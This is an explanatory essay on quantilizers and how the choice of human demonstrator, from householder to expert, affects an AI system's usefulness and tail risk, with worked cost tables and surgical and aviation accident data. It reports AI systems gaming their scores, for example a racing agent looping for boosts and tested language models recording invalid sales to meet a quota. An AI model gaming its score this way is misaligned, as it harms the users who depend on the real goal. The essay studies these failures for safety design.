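# Domain experts as demonstrators for AI systems: usefulness, safety records and the risk of rare disasters

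## What a demonstrator is and how its risks carry over to an AI system

In AI safety research, a demonstrator is a person, real or imagined, whose likely actions an AI system takes as its starting point. The system chooses among actions the demonstrator might take, rather than searching all possible actions for the one that best achieves a goal. Designers can seldom write down everything they care about, and a system that pursues an incomplete goal with great skill may reach it by means that nobody wanted. Most people would never use such means, so a system that stays close to what people do inherits some of their restraint. It also inherits their mistakes and occasional misdeeds, and the harm these cause depends on who the demonstrator is. Domain experts such as pilots, surgeons, engineers and biologists are an obvious choice because their ordinary actions are more useful than other people's,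 but their rare bad actions may also do more damage.

### Why limit a system to human actions

Suppose a family asks an AI system to cut next month's electricity bill. The system ranks actions by a score, which is an imperfect measure of success. Here, the score is the number of dollars the system expects each action to save, and it doesn't account for fire safety or the law. A system that takes the highest-scoring action will run a cable around the meter, since nothing else brings the bill so close to zero. The family didn't rule this out because they never thought of it.

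Real systems have behaved similarly. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, lists several cases, including a program that circled forever in a racing game to keep hitting a single boost, and simulated creatures that reached high walking speeds by growing large legs and falling over.

Most householders who want a lower electricity bill hang out the washing or change the light bulbs. A system that copied them would rarely tamper with the meter, but it would also save no more than they do. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a system called a quantilizer in *Quantilizers: A safer alternative to maximizers for limited optimization*, a paper for a 2016 workshop. A quantilizer picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of the things a person might do. MIRI's announcement of the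 work, *New paper*, describes the result as a compromise between a human and a system that maximizes its score.

### The algorithm on ten actions

A quantilizer needs a base distribution, meaning the probabilities with which the demonstrator would take each possible action. It then works as follows.

1. Score every action and sort the list from best to worst.
2. Go down the list, adding up the base probabilities, until the total reaches q.
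3. Discard everything below that point.
4. Draw one of the remaining actions at random, in proportion to its base probability.

The table applies this to the electricity bill with q = 0.1, using invented figures. The hidden cost is the expected harm that the score leaves out. For the cable around the meter, it is $300, based on a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fire that does $300,000 of damage.

| Action | Score (saving) | Base probability | Hidden cost | Probability at q = 0.1 |
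|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run a cable around the meter | $120 | 1% | $300 | 10% |
| Switch off the fridge and freezer | $40 | 2% | $50 | 20% |
| Move to a cheaper electricity plan | $30 | 7% | 0 | 70% |
| Turn the heating down | $25 | 15% | 0 | 0 |
| Dry clothes on a line | $18 | 15% | 0 | 0 |
| Run appliances at night | $12 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Replace old light bulbs | $9 | 15% | 0 | 0 |
| Take shorter showers | $7 | 15% | 0 | 0 |
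| Unplug idle devices | $4 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Do nothing | $0 | 10% | 0 | 0 |

The top three actions have base probabilities that add up to exactly 10%, so the quantilizer keeps those three and makes each ten times as likely. If q were 0.2, the cutoff would fall within "turn the heating down", and the quantilizer would keep only enough of that action's probability to reach 20%.

Expected cost is the probability of each harm multiplied by its size, summed over all the harms that the score leaves out. For the householder it comes to $4 a month. Three of those four dollars are tail risk, the part that comes from rare and very large harms, since they reflect one chance in 100,000 of a house fire. Harder selection changes the balance quickly:

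| Method | Expected saving | Expected hidden cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the householder (q = 1) | $14.55 | $4 | $10.55 |
| Quantilize, q = 0.5 | $23.50 | $8 | $15.50 |
| Quantilize, q = 0.1 | $41 | $40 | $1 |
| Take the top-scoring action | $120 | $300 | –$180 |

Mild selection does better than plain copying here, but hard selection loses that gain. Nobody running the system would see this from the score, which keeps rising down the table. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of unsolved problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, describes the same problem. It likens the selection setting to a knob that seems to improve performance while raising the risk, until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

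### The guarantee and its proof

Write D(a) for the demonstrator's probability of taking action a, and Q(a) for the quantilizer's. An action well inside the kept fraction has Q(a) = D(a)/q. An action on the boundary gets whatever probability remains, which is never more than D(a)/q, and a discarded action gets zero. So for every action,

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q.

No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was for the demonstrator. Now let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, and suppose that it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) keeps the inequality, and adding up over all actions gives

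Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a)·c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the demonstrator's. In Taylor's illustration, a system with q = 0.1 has at most 10 times the expected cost of its base distribution, and one with q = 0.01 has at most 100 times. In the household example, the quantilizer's expected cost is $40 and the householder's is $4, which is exactly the limit, because all the hidden costs happen to be among the top-scoring tenth of actions. If the costs had been among the discarded actions, the quantilizer would have been safer than the householder.

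The proof requires no knowledge of which actions are dangerous. *Embedded Agency* compares the base distribution to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A randomly picked apple is very likely safe, even if nobody can be sure that any particular apple is. A designer who can estimate the demonstrator's expected cost, and who knows how much cost is tolerable, can use the formula to find the smallest acceptable q. If the householder's expected cost is $4 and the family will accept $8, q can be as low as 4/8, or 0.5.

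Taylor also showed that no other method with the same limit on expected harm achieves a higher expected score. Taylor's post *Another view of quantilizers* treats the score as an estimate of what people really want that is accurate on average over the base distribution but may be badly wrong about any single action. In the worst case, all of the error falls on the action whose probability the system raises by the largest factor, so a method exceeds the limit if it makes any action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score possible under that cap by making the highest-scoring actions 1/q times as likely and giving the rest zero probability.

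The guarantee depends on costs never being negative. Suppose that unplugging idle devices also prevents $35 of expected fire damage each time, a benefit that the score ignores. The householder does it 10% of the time, which lowers their net hidden cost from $4 to 50 cents. The quantilizer never unplugs anything and still costs $40, which is 80 times as much. Carey's post *when to use quantilization* concludes that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only exact copying of the demonstrator keeps any guarantee. Skilled people do many useful things that no performance target rewards, such as checking a dosage a second time, and hard selection on a narrow score can remove these habits.

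### Limits that Taylor names

Using a quantilizer repeatedly weakens its protection. For example, a fire might start only if the family disables a circuit breaker one month and overloads the same circuit the next. If a householder does each of these 1% of the time, independently, both happen in 1 of 10,000 cases. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that decides each month separately may do each 10% of the time, so both can happen in 1 of 100 cases, a hundredfold increase. Over n decisions, the factor can reach (1/q)^n. If the harms of separate decisions simply add up, the factor stays at 1/q, but a designer would have to know that in advance. Ranking whole two-month plans and quantilizing once restores the original bound, but selects less strongly in each month.

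Taylor also warns of problems when the ordinary actions in the base distribution tend to have very high or very low value. A person's record may look harmless on average because large hidden benefits offset large hidden harms. Selection can then keep the harms and lose the benefits, as it did with the idle devices.

A quantilizer's safety and usefulness both depend on its base distribution. In a wider research agenda, Taylor (2016) and co-authors call choosing this distribution the main problem with quantilizers. They want one from which a random action is safe, but whose top 1% of actions will probably solve the task. An ordinary householder's actions meet both demands when the task is handling an electricity bill. When the task is designing a vaccine, even the top 1% of an ordinary person's possible actions would not produce one, and making q smaller only multiplies the permitted harm.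 This is the main reason to look for a more skilled demonstrator.

Changing the demonstrator also changes which actions count as strange. One objection to systems that aim for "good enough" is that they might build a maximizer to do the job for them. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will avoid this if such delegation would be bizarre under its base distribution. That reply is convincing when the demonstrator is a householder, but less so when it is a software engineer, who may write optimization programs every week. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to make the systems it builds quantilizers too.

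### A related restraint in current language models

Developers of language models use a looser version of the same idea. They train a base model to predict text, then adjust it by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model, trained on people's judgments, scores the outputs. To keep this training from optimizing the score too far, they subtract a constant β multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base model. KL divergence is the logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become, averaged over the adjusted model's outputs. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a larger β keeps the model closer to the base model and leaves less room to raise the score. The base model takes the place of the demonstrator, and β roughly corresponds to q.

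A KL penalty and a quantilizer treat rare actions differently, because KL divergence is an average, while a quantilizer's limit applies to every action separately. Raising an output's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred, with the proportions of everything else unchanged, makes it 10,000 times as likely but produces a KL divergence of only about 0.08. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a divergence of about 2.3 but never makes any output more than ten times as likely. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if the score's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous overestimates are not very rare, a model can reach an arbitrarily high score with almost no KL divergence while doing no better than the base model at what people want. The two scoring models they tested appeared to be light-tailed, which is reassuring about those models. *Tail-Aware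 Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) recommends a different penalty, Rényi regularization, which limits the influence of extreme scores.

Best-of-n sampling comes closer to quantilizing. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a procedure that draws n outputs from the base model and returns the one with the highest score. An output can be returned only if it is among the n draws, so it is at most n times as likely as under the base model. Here n has the same role as 1/q in quantilizing.

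Developers differ in how strictly they apply the KL penalty. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) calls it a key ingredient of RLHF, but notes that some researchers want to drop it when they train models to reason on problems with checkable answers. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on the Chinese model of that name, says that a weak penalty, or none, can give better results in mathematics. That makes sense when the score captures nearly everything that matters. A restraint based on human behavior matters most when the score is poor, as it is for much expert work.

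### What changes when the demonstrator is imagined

A designer could record a real electrician at work and quantilize over the recordings. Alternatively, the system could predict what an electrician would do and use those predictions as the base distribution. This imagined demonstrator is cheaper and covers situations that no electrician has met. However, the guarantee then limits expected harm to a multiple of the predicted electrician's, which may differ from any real electrician's. A thousand recordings would probably contain no example of an act that electricians commit once in a million jobs. A predictive model has to assign that act some probability with almost no data, and if it assigns one in ten thousand, the system starts with a hundred times the real risk before any selection.

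The designer also has to describe the imagined person as a type, such as "an electrician" or "a licensed electrician with ten years of experience", rather than as an individual. A perfect prediction of one particular electrician on one particular morning would put nearly all its probability on a single action, leaving the quantilizer almost nothing to choose from. Variation among people and occasions provides the range of actions it needs. Each description covers a different population, with its own careless and dishonest people along with the good ones.

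### Who counts as an expert

An expert is someone who reliably does better than most people at the tasks of a field. The most direct evidence of expertise is demonstrated performance, such as a surgeon's patients surviving more often than comparable patients of other surgeons, or an engineer's designs holding up under test. Where nobody has measured results, people rely on credentials, such as licenses and degrees, or on experience, in years or hours of practice.

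Credentials, experience and skill don't always go together. A newly licensed pilot has the credential but few hours in the air. A doctor may practice for thirty years without learning how former patients fared, and so repeat the same mistake throughout. A self-taught programmer may find security flaws that colleagues with doctorates miss. These differences also matter for safety, because a licensing board can check a person's conduct and withdraw the license, whereas a high score on a skills test brings no such oversight. Measured performance also mostly reflects routine work, so a hundred successful operations show that a surgeon is good at operating but provide very little evidence about an event that happens once in 100,000.

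The 1/q guarantee holds whichever of these people is the demonstrator. If an electrician replaces the householder, the quantilizer can choose from better ways to save money. The electrician could also bypass the meter well enough that nobody would notice, and might be more or less inclined than the householder to try. The choice of demonstrator matters because the system may multiply that person's harm by as much as 1/q.

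## Comparing an expert with an ordinary person as demonstrator

An expert may do more harm per action than an ordinary person and still be the safer demonstrator. The system can use a typical piece of the expert's work, but it may have to search among an ordinary person's very unusual actions to find one that completes the task. A fair comparison therefore needs each person's expected harm per action and their chance of succeeding at the task.

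### Errors, violations and deliberate harm

Suppose a family wants power back in a dead circuit by this evening, and the score measures only whether the lights come on. The system can imagine either a householder or an electrician at work. Either of them might make an error, an unintended departure from what the person meant to do or should have done, such as connecting the wrong wire. Either might commit a violation, a deliberate departure from a known rule, usually without any wish to cause harm, such as fitting an oversized fuse. Very rarely, one of them might want to do damage. The table splits each person's expected cost among these three kinds of harm, using invented figures:

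| Kind of harm | Householder | Electrician |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 1 in 500 × $1,500 = $3 | 1 in 50 × $300 = $6 |
| Violations | 1 in 1,000 × $1,000 = $1 | 1 in 100 × $300 = $3 |
| Deliberate harm | less than 1 cent | 1 in 1,000,000 × $1,000,000 = $1 |
| Expected cost per action | $4 | $10 |

Each row needs its own estimate because different evidence bears on it. A record of 10,000 jobs by electricians would probably show about 200 harmful errors, 100 harmful violations and no sabotage, so anyone who relied on it would estimate an expected cost of $9, which is close enough to $10. An engineer who also works on the regional grid might have a harm ceiling of $1 billion, which is the most damage that one action or plan could do given the engineer's skill and access. With the same one-in-a-million chance of sabotage, the engineer's expected cost would be $1,009, but anyone who relied on a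 record of 10,000 jobs would still estimate $9.

### Three meanings of "safer"

Asking whether the expert is safer may mean asking about harm per action, harm after the system has selected by score, or harm per useful result. The householder causes less harm per action, $4 against the expert's $10, partly because most householders would leave the circuit alone or phone somebody rather than open the electrical panel and risk wiring it wrongly.

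In this example, electricians cause more expected harm than householders per action, but less per useful result. Suppose one householder action in 1,000 restores the power by evening, compared with one electrician action in five. Householders would then need 1,000 actions on average to succeed once, causing 1,000 × $4 = $4,000 of expected harm. Electricians would need five, causing 5 × $10 = $50.

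A quantilizer discards the actions that fail, so the family bears only the harm from the one action the system takes. If the system keeps exactly the actions that reach the target, q equals the demonstrator's chance of reaching it. The 1/q guarantee then limits expected harm to at most C/q, where C is the demonstrator's expected cost. This gives $4,000 and $50 again, but now as upper bounds.

The expert has the lower ceiling when

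C(expert) / q(expert) < C(ordinary) / q(ordinary),

which is the same as

C(expert) / C(ordinary) < q(expert) / q(ordinary).

Here the right side is (1/5) ÷ (1/1,000) = 200, so the expert's guarantee is worse than the householder's only if the expert's expected cost is more than 200 times the householder's, or $800. The electrician's expected cost is well below that limit. The grid engineer's is $1,009, so the engineer's guarantee is worse than the householder's, even if the engineer is just as good at repairing the circuit.

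Best-of-n sampling leads to the same ratio. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* explains that its chance of finding a rare exploit depends on the exploit's base probability and the number of draws. Suppose a dangerous trick outscores every other action, and householders use it once in 100,000 actions. A system that draws 1,000 householder actions has about a 1% chance of finding it. A system that needs only five draws from an electrician has the same risk if electricians use the trick once in 500 actions, 200 times as often as householders do.

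The break-even ratio depends heavily on the task. Perhaps 90% of householders and 99% of electricians can change a light bulb, so the ratio for that task is only 1.1, and almost any extra danger from the expert outweighs the gain in skill. The ratio is also sensitive to the householder's chance of success, which is hard to estimate. If the householder's chance of restoring power is really one in 10,000, the ratio is 2,000 instead of 200.

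The two people must also be compared on the same target. A family with access to an electrician may start asking for more, such as a complete rewiring by evening. If the electrician manages that only once in 1,000 actions, the electrician's ceiling rises to $10,000, above the householder's ceiling for the original repair. The expert makes the system safer only if the designer uses some of the expert's added skill to select less strongly.

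### How the link between score and harm changes the answer

How close a quantilizer comes to its ceiling depends on s, the share of the demonstrator's expected cost that comes from actions that meet the target. The expected cost after selection is exactly

s × C / q.

When s = 1, this is the ceiling. When harm is unrelated to score, the kept fraction q of actions carries the same fraction of the harm, so s = q and the expected cost is simply C. Selection then multiplies nothing, and the expert loses the advantage that the break-even calculation seemed to offer. The choice of demonstrator can flip on this point alone:

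| Where the harm lies | Householder | Electrician |
|---|---|---|
| Only in actions that restore the power | $4,000 | $50 |
| Equally in all attempts at repair | $400 | $10 |
| Equally in all actions | $4 | $10 |
| Only in actions that fail | $0 | $0 |

The second row assumes that only one householder in 100 attempts the repair, that one attempt in ten works, and that electricians always attempt it. I think this is closer to real skilled work than the third row is. Ordinary people have low rates of harm in dangerous fields largely because they stay out of them. A system that selects for results removes the people who stayed out, so the householders who remain are amateurs who attempted the repair.

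The link also differs among the three kinds of harm. A miswired circuit usually stays dead, so selection tends to remove errors. A violation often saves time or gets around an obstacle, so selection tends to favor it. A saboteur may do the visible task well or badly, so selection may either favor or remove deliberate harm. Suppose that jobs that restore the power account for 5% of the electrician's error cost, 60% of the violation cost and 20% of the cost of deliberate harm. With q = 1/5, the cost of errors falls from $6 to $1.50, the cost of violations rises from $3 to $9, and the cost of deliberate harm stays at $1. The total rises only from $10 to $11.50, but violations now make up 78% of it. An expert who has an excellent accident record but habitually cuts corners may therefore be a poor demonstrator.

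Experiments on language models give some idea of how often high scores and unwanted behavior go together. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its developers and users did not intend. In one, a sales assistant can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale, such as a colleague's. Every frontier model tested took such actions at least sometimes in most of the settings. In four pairs of open models, the version with further reinforcement learning for reasoning did so more often, by 32% to 170%. Every setting rewarded misconduct by design, so these rates don't measure how often ordinary jobs offer the same temptation, but they are a good reason not to assume that harm is unrelated to score.

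Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, measured the link more directly. They proved that the quality of a best-of-n result depends only on the true quality of the outputs at each score rank, with the top ranks counting most. At 64 draws, about half of the selected outputs come from the top 1% by score. They also tested 13 scoring models on five tasks with known right answers. The top-scoring eighth of outputs was at least as good as the average output in 59 of the 65 combinations, and worse in the other six, all on one set of programming problems. With the scoring model InternLM2-7B, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs instead of a random one lowered the share of correct programs by 17 percentage points.

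High scores usually went with better work, and the exceptions were concentrated in one field. However, incorrect answers to test problems are ordinary errors, and these data don't measure disasters. Gui and colleagues also show that a tester needs roughly 1,000 draws to find a fault confined to the top thousandth of the ranking. A system that models the householder would be choosing from that thousandth, while one that models the electrician would be choosing from the top fifth, where checking a few dozen examples could reveal any common problem.

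### When the target is too high

Selection can also fail to make a demonstrator more useful. Kwa and colleagues analyzed a system that keeps only actions above a score threshold, where the score is the true value plus an independent error. If the errors have much heavier tails than the true values, raising the threshold eventually brings the expected true value back to the demonstrator's average. If the errors are sufficiently light-tailed and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value rises without limit. Even when selection adds nothing, the selected actions are on average as good as the demonstrator's usual work, which is a reason to prefer an expert. However, Kwa and colleagues warn that the errors do not appear to be independent in practice. Gui and colleagues prove that if errors are instead largest for bad actions, even normally distributed errors can make hard selection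 worse than choosing at random.

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) examines a similar method, which copies only the actions from successful attempts. Russo proved that copying these actions exactly never lowers the true success rate. How much it helps depends on how much the demonstrator's actions vary in their chances of success. For a single decision, the relative improvement equals the variance of those chances divided by the square of their mean. If a person chooses equally between actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, the success rate rises from 50% to only 50.005%. Selecting successful attempts therefore adds little when an expert is very consistent, and most of the benefit comes from imitating the expert.

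The result changes when a designer replaces true success with a high numerical target. Russo gives an example with 100 options. Ninety-nine have an average payoff of 0.5 but swing between very good and very bad results, and one reliably yields about 0.9. With a target of 0.8, the reliable option succeeds 92% of the time, against about 30% for a typical volatile one, so selection favors the reliable option. With a target of 0.99, the reliable option succeeds only 1.5% of the time and the volatile one about 6%, so selection favors the volatile options and the average payoff falls.

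Careful experts resemble the reliable option. If only spectacular results meet the target, a reckless amateur may be more likely to reach it than a careful professional, in which case the break-even ratio falls below one. The professional would then need a lower expected cost than the amateur just to have the same guarantee.

### Carey's condition and where the guarantee fails

Carey treats performance as the sum of a visible score and a hidden part, which can be good or bad. Demonstrations are "k-adequate" if the hidden part averages no worse than –k over the demonstrator's actions. The reasoning is that a teacher who leaves something out of the instructions must show it by example. If the hidden part is never positive, k can be the expected cost C; otherwise k is a net figure, in which hidden benefits offset hidden harms.

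If the hidden benefit of an action never exceeds b, the quantilizer's expected performance is at least

expected score – k/q – b(1 – q)/q.

The last term accounts for the benefits that selection may remove. With b = $1, it lowers the guarantee by $999 for the householder and by $4 for the electrician. Electricians probably provide larger hidden benefits, for example by noticing a dangerous fault in another room, but these would have to be about 250 times as large as the householder's before the term lowered the electrician's guarantee by more.

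Carey also worked out which method has the best guarantee under other assumptions:

| Hidden part of the outcome | Method with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Benefits have a limit, harms don't | Quantilizing |
| Harms have a limit, benefits don't | Taking the top-scoring action or copying exactly, depending on the numbers |
| Neither has a limit | Copying exactly |

The choice of demonstrator matters much less when harms are limited. If nothing the system can do would cause more than $50 of hidden damage, the top-scoring action is guaranteed to be worth at least its score minus $50, whoever the demonstrator is. Such a limit is believable for sorting photographs but not for designing a virus. When both benefits and harms are unlimited, the designer needs an expert, because only an expert is useful enough to copy as is.

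No guarantee covers actions that the demonstrator would never take. Carey repeats Taylor's proof that, if hidden harm has no limit, any method that gives such an action a positive probability has unbounded losses. A designer therefore can't start with a harmless ordinary person as the demonstrator, add a few expert techniques that person would never use, and keep the original guarantee.

### Carey's three experiments

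Carey tested quantilizers on three simple games, giving each system a score that differed from the real aim. The systems learned from recordings of people playing. Carey compared quantilizers with q between 0.5 and 0.01 to plain imitation and to a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the score.

| Game | Recordings | Score | Real aim | Quantilizer compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
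| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right | Reach the finish quickly | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Forward lean | Stay up and move forward | Much better at q = 0.01, otherwise similar |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game points | Points without trapping the ball between bumpers | Somewhat worse |

The score maximizers exploited the score in all three games. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the one-legged hopper leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers beat the maximizers in every game. But the abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines" is too broad, because quantilizers clearly beat imitation only in Hopper. They did somewhat worse than imitation in Video Pinball, the one game where the theory provides a guarantee.

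A shortage of good examples may explain part of this. The top 1% of the recordings contains about 38 games in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball. Carey points out that a real quantilizer learns an approximation of the demonstrator's behavior from samples, so it can fall short of the theoretical guarantee. An expert demonstrator would reduce this problem, because a designer would need about 38,000 recordings of householders to collect 38 successful repairs, but only 190 of electricians. Carey's experiments support quantilizing over maximizing, but they don't test the choice of demonstrator because they didn't compare skilled players with unskilled ones.

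### A threshold rule for best-of-n

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, looked for the method of choosing a language model's outputs that has the highest expected score when there is a penalty for making outputs more than M times as likely as under the base model. They proved that the best method keeps only outputs above a score threshold, which the base model exceeds with probability 1/M, and leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. This is a quantilizer with q = 1/M.

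The threshold rule is easy to run. The system draws N outputs, ranks them by score, and returns a random one from the top N/M. With 1,000 draws and M = 5, it picks from the best 200, while plain best-of-n returns the single best. Sriraman and Block show that plain best-of-n can perform very well if the designer chooses the number of draws carefully, but that more draws make it more likely to pick an output that the score overrates. With the threshold rule, adding draws doesn't increase that risk, because M sets the strength of selection.

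The guarantee is also stronger for a skilled base. One part of the possible loss is proportional to M times the scorer's error rate, which is how often it picks the wrong one of two typical outputs. If the scorer is wrong on 2% of pairs, this product is 0.1 for a base that needs M = 5 and 20 for a base that needs M = 1,000. The loss can only range from 0 to 1, so a bound of 20 guarantees nothing. A scorer may well make more mistakes on expert work, which is harder to judge, but at M = 5 its error rate could be several times higher before the bound stopped guaranteeing anything.

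These results concern the win rate, or how often a judge prefers the system's output to one from the base model. Win rate gives every lost comparison the same weight, whether the losing answer has a spelling mistake or causes a blackout. Sriraman and Block note that a very large difference in reward on a small set of outputs hardly affects the win rate. The grid engineer could give better advice than a householder 99 times out of 100 and have an excellent win rate, even if nearly all of the engineer's expected harm came from a one-in-a-million act of sabotage.

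## Reading the accident records of experienced professionals

Win rates don't reveal rare harm, so a designer who wants to know how dangerous an expert is will probably turn to accident records. Researchers have compiled large ones for surgeons, hospital doctors, pilots and industrial workers. They mostly record errors, the largest item in the electrician's expected cost. Frequent, recent practice makes errors rarer, often by a factor of two or three. Years in a profession have a weaker and less consistent effect. The records provide very little evidence about disasters, even when they cover millions of hours of work.

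Nearly all this research compares experienced professionals with less experienced ones, because untrained people are not allowed to do work such as pancreatic surgery. It is therefore more useful to a designer choosing among experts than to one choosing between an expert and an ordinary person.

### Practice and ordinary errors

People get hurt most often when they are new to a job. *Association between Occupational Injury and Subsequent Employment Termination*, a study of newly hired manufacturing workers, cites early US government data in which injury rates were highest in the first three months. *Job tenure and work injuries* found that workers in an Italian cohort also had a lower risk of injury the longer they had held a job. This was true at all ages and clearest among workers under 30, and it remained true after the researchers adjusted for industry, company size, region and country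 of birth. Experience from earlier jobs also protected workers over 30.

Many of the most striking figures in this field are shares of accidents, which are easy to misread as accident rates. *Active learning and sector-specific simulations mitigate the first-month injury risk*, a 2026 review, mentions a study of Bhutanese technical institutes in which workers with less than a month in the job had 67% of all accidents. Mining workers in their first year had 28% of more than 86,000 injuries between 1995 and 2004. Their injury rate would be nearly three times the average if they made up 10% of the workforce, but below average if they made up 40%. *The Impact of Job, Site, and Industry Experience on Worker Health* notes that even the largest meta-analyses have produced mixed findings.

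Injuries to workers are also an imperfect guide to the harm a system would do in their place, because many of them hurt only the worker. Surgery provides more direct evidence, because a surgeon's mistakes harm the patient. The table compares surgeons who perform an operation often with those who perform it rarely, or a surgeon's early operations with later ones.

| Operation | Comparison | Deaths |
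|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic resection | Low-volume against high-volume surgeons | Odds 3.61 times as high |
| Lung resection | Low-volume against high-volume surgeons | Odds 1.24 times as high |
| Hip replacement | Low-volume against high-volume surgeons | Odds 1.8 times as high at three months |
| Hip fracture | High-volume against low-volume surgeons | Odds 0.92 times as high, which could be chance |
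| Esophageal cancer surgery | Before and after about the 16th case | 4.5%, then 2.5% |
| Repair of a torn aorta | First 10 cases and those after the 30th | 15.0%, then 9.0% |

The first two rows come from *Surgeon volume and operative mortality in the United States* (2003), which covered all 474,108 Medicare patients who had one of eight heart, blood-vessel or cancer operations in 1998 and 1999. For all eight operations, patients were less likely to die if their surgeon did the operation more often. If 4% of pancreas patients died under surgeons who often did the operation, an odds ratio of 3.61 would mean that about 13% died under surgeons who rarely did it.

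Newer findings are mostly consistent with this. The hip replacement figure comes from five studies pooled in *The effect of surgeon volume on outcomes after total hip arthroplasty*, a 2026 meta-analysis. The twelve-month estimate was too imprecise to rule out either group being much safer. *The volume–outcome relationship for hip fractures* found no clear difference in deaths between busy and less busy surgeons. *Relationship between surgeon volume and outcomes*, a review of earlier reviews, supports a benefit from higher volume for most procedures but could not recommend a minimum number of operations.

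The last two rows are better evidence of learning, because they order operations by how many the surgeon had already done. The aorta figures, from *Learning curve for open surgical repair of acute type A aortic dissection*, cover 704 patients, 76 of whom died. Mortality was 7.3% in a surgeon's 21st to 30th cases and 9.0% afterwards, so the gain seems to come early. *Surgeon Volume and Surgeon Age in Relation to Proficiency Gain Curves*, the source of the esophageal figures, found that surgeons who operated less often needed 37 cases to improve rather than 16, and their improvement could have been due to chance. Becker's Hospital Review's *Surgeons get better with experience, study shows* describes a review in which surgeons similarly improved with practice and then leveled off. In three of the reviewed studies, some surgeons later got worse.

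Pilots' crash risk also levels off with experience. *Age, Flight Experience, and Risk of Crash Involvement* (Li, Baker and colleagues, 2003) followed 3,306 commuter airline and air taxi pilots from 1987 to 1997, who had 66 crashes in 12.9 million hours of flying. Pilots who began the study with 5,000 to 9,999 hours had a 57% lower risk of crashing than those with fewer, and hours beyond 10,000 brought no further benefit. Because there were only 66 crashes, the true reduction could plausibly have been anywhere from 13% to 79%.

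Private flying shows why the choice of denominator matters. Paul Craig's book *The Killing Zone* (2001) argued that private pilots are in most danger between about 50 and 350 flight hours, when fatal accidents are most common. Knecht's 2015 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, *Predicting Accident Rates From General Aviation Pilot Total Flight Hours*, found that pilots without accidents also clustered at low hours. Differences in the number of pilots explained about 71% of the pattern. When Knecht divided accidents by pilots, the period of raised risk extended well beyond 2,000 hours. Some of that may reflect how much people fly, because pilots who fly more often have more chances to crash in a year.

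In Knecht's data, pilots with an instrument rating, which qualifies them to fly in cloud, had about 2.3 serious or fatal accidents per 100,000 hours, against 8.5 for pilots without one. But because the rated pilots flew about four times as many hours each, slightly more of them had such an accident over the 4.65 years of data (2.9%, compared with 2.6% of the others). An AI system that takes one action at a time from an expert faces a risk closer to the hourly one.

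These gains are worthwhile, but they are small compared with the gap in usefulness between an expert and an ordinary person. If practice cut the cost of the electrician's errors from $6 to $3, total expected cost would fall from $10 to $7 and the ceiling after selection would fall from $50 to $35, whereas the householder's ceiling was $4,000.

### Why years of practice are a poor guide

Medical evidence gives little support for a designer trying to get these gains by imagining an expert with thirty years in the profession. Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005), in *The Relationship between Clinical Experience and Quality of Health Care*, reviewed 62 evaluations of how doctors' performance varied with age or years in practice. In 32 of them (52%), longer-serving doctors did worse on every outcome. In another 13 (21%), they did worse on some outcomes and no differently on the rest. Only one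 evaluation found that they did better on every outcome.

Much of this result comes from what the evaluations measured. Of the 62 evaluations, 55 tested doctors' knowledge or adherence to current standards, and only seven measured patients' health. Younger doctors did better in all 12 studies of knowledge. In one, doctors under 40 were more likely to know which heart attack treatments improved survival, and less likely to believe in treatments that trials had discredited. They may simply have learned the newer evidence in medical school.

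The strongest of the seven health studies covered 39,007 heart attack patients and 4,546 doctors. Mortality rose by 0.5% for each year since the doctor had graduated, after adjustment for specialty and the number of patients seen. The standard error was 0.27%, so the result could be due to chance.

A later review, *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality* (2021), found a different balance in 63 evaluations published between 2004 and 2020. Experienced doctors did better on at least some outcomes in 43% of them and worse in 22%. The rest found no association. More experience was associated with safer care, particularly in surgery, but the review found no firm evidence of a link with other aspects of quality. Both reviews mainly count studies, so a small survey counts as much as a national database, and the percentages don't show how large any effect is.

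*Physician age and outcomes in elderly patients in hospital in the US* (Tsugawa, Newhouse and colleagues, 2017) had a better design. Its sample contained 736,537 admissions and 18,854 hospitalists, doctors who treat only patients in hospital and usually work fixed shifts. A patient's hospitalist depends largely on who is on duty that day, so older and younger doctors in the same hospital see similar patients.

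Among patients whose doctor was under 40, 10.8% died within 30 days, compared with 12.1% of those whose doctor was 60 or over. The gap depended on the doctor's workload. For doctors with fewer than about 90 admissions a year, each additional ten years in their age went with 19% higher odds that a patient died, compared with 6% for doctors with a medium workload. For doctors with more than about 200 admissions a year, the increase was 1%, which could easily be chance, and their patients had the lowest mortality overall.

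Regular practice may have maintained older doctors' skills, but Tsugawa and colleagues describe other possible explanations. Doctors whose skills are declining may take on less work or be given less. Older hospitalists also trained before hospital medicine became a specialty in the 1990s, so today's young doctors may not decline in the same way as they age.

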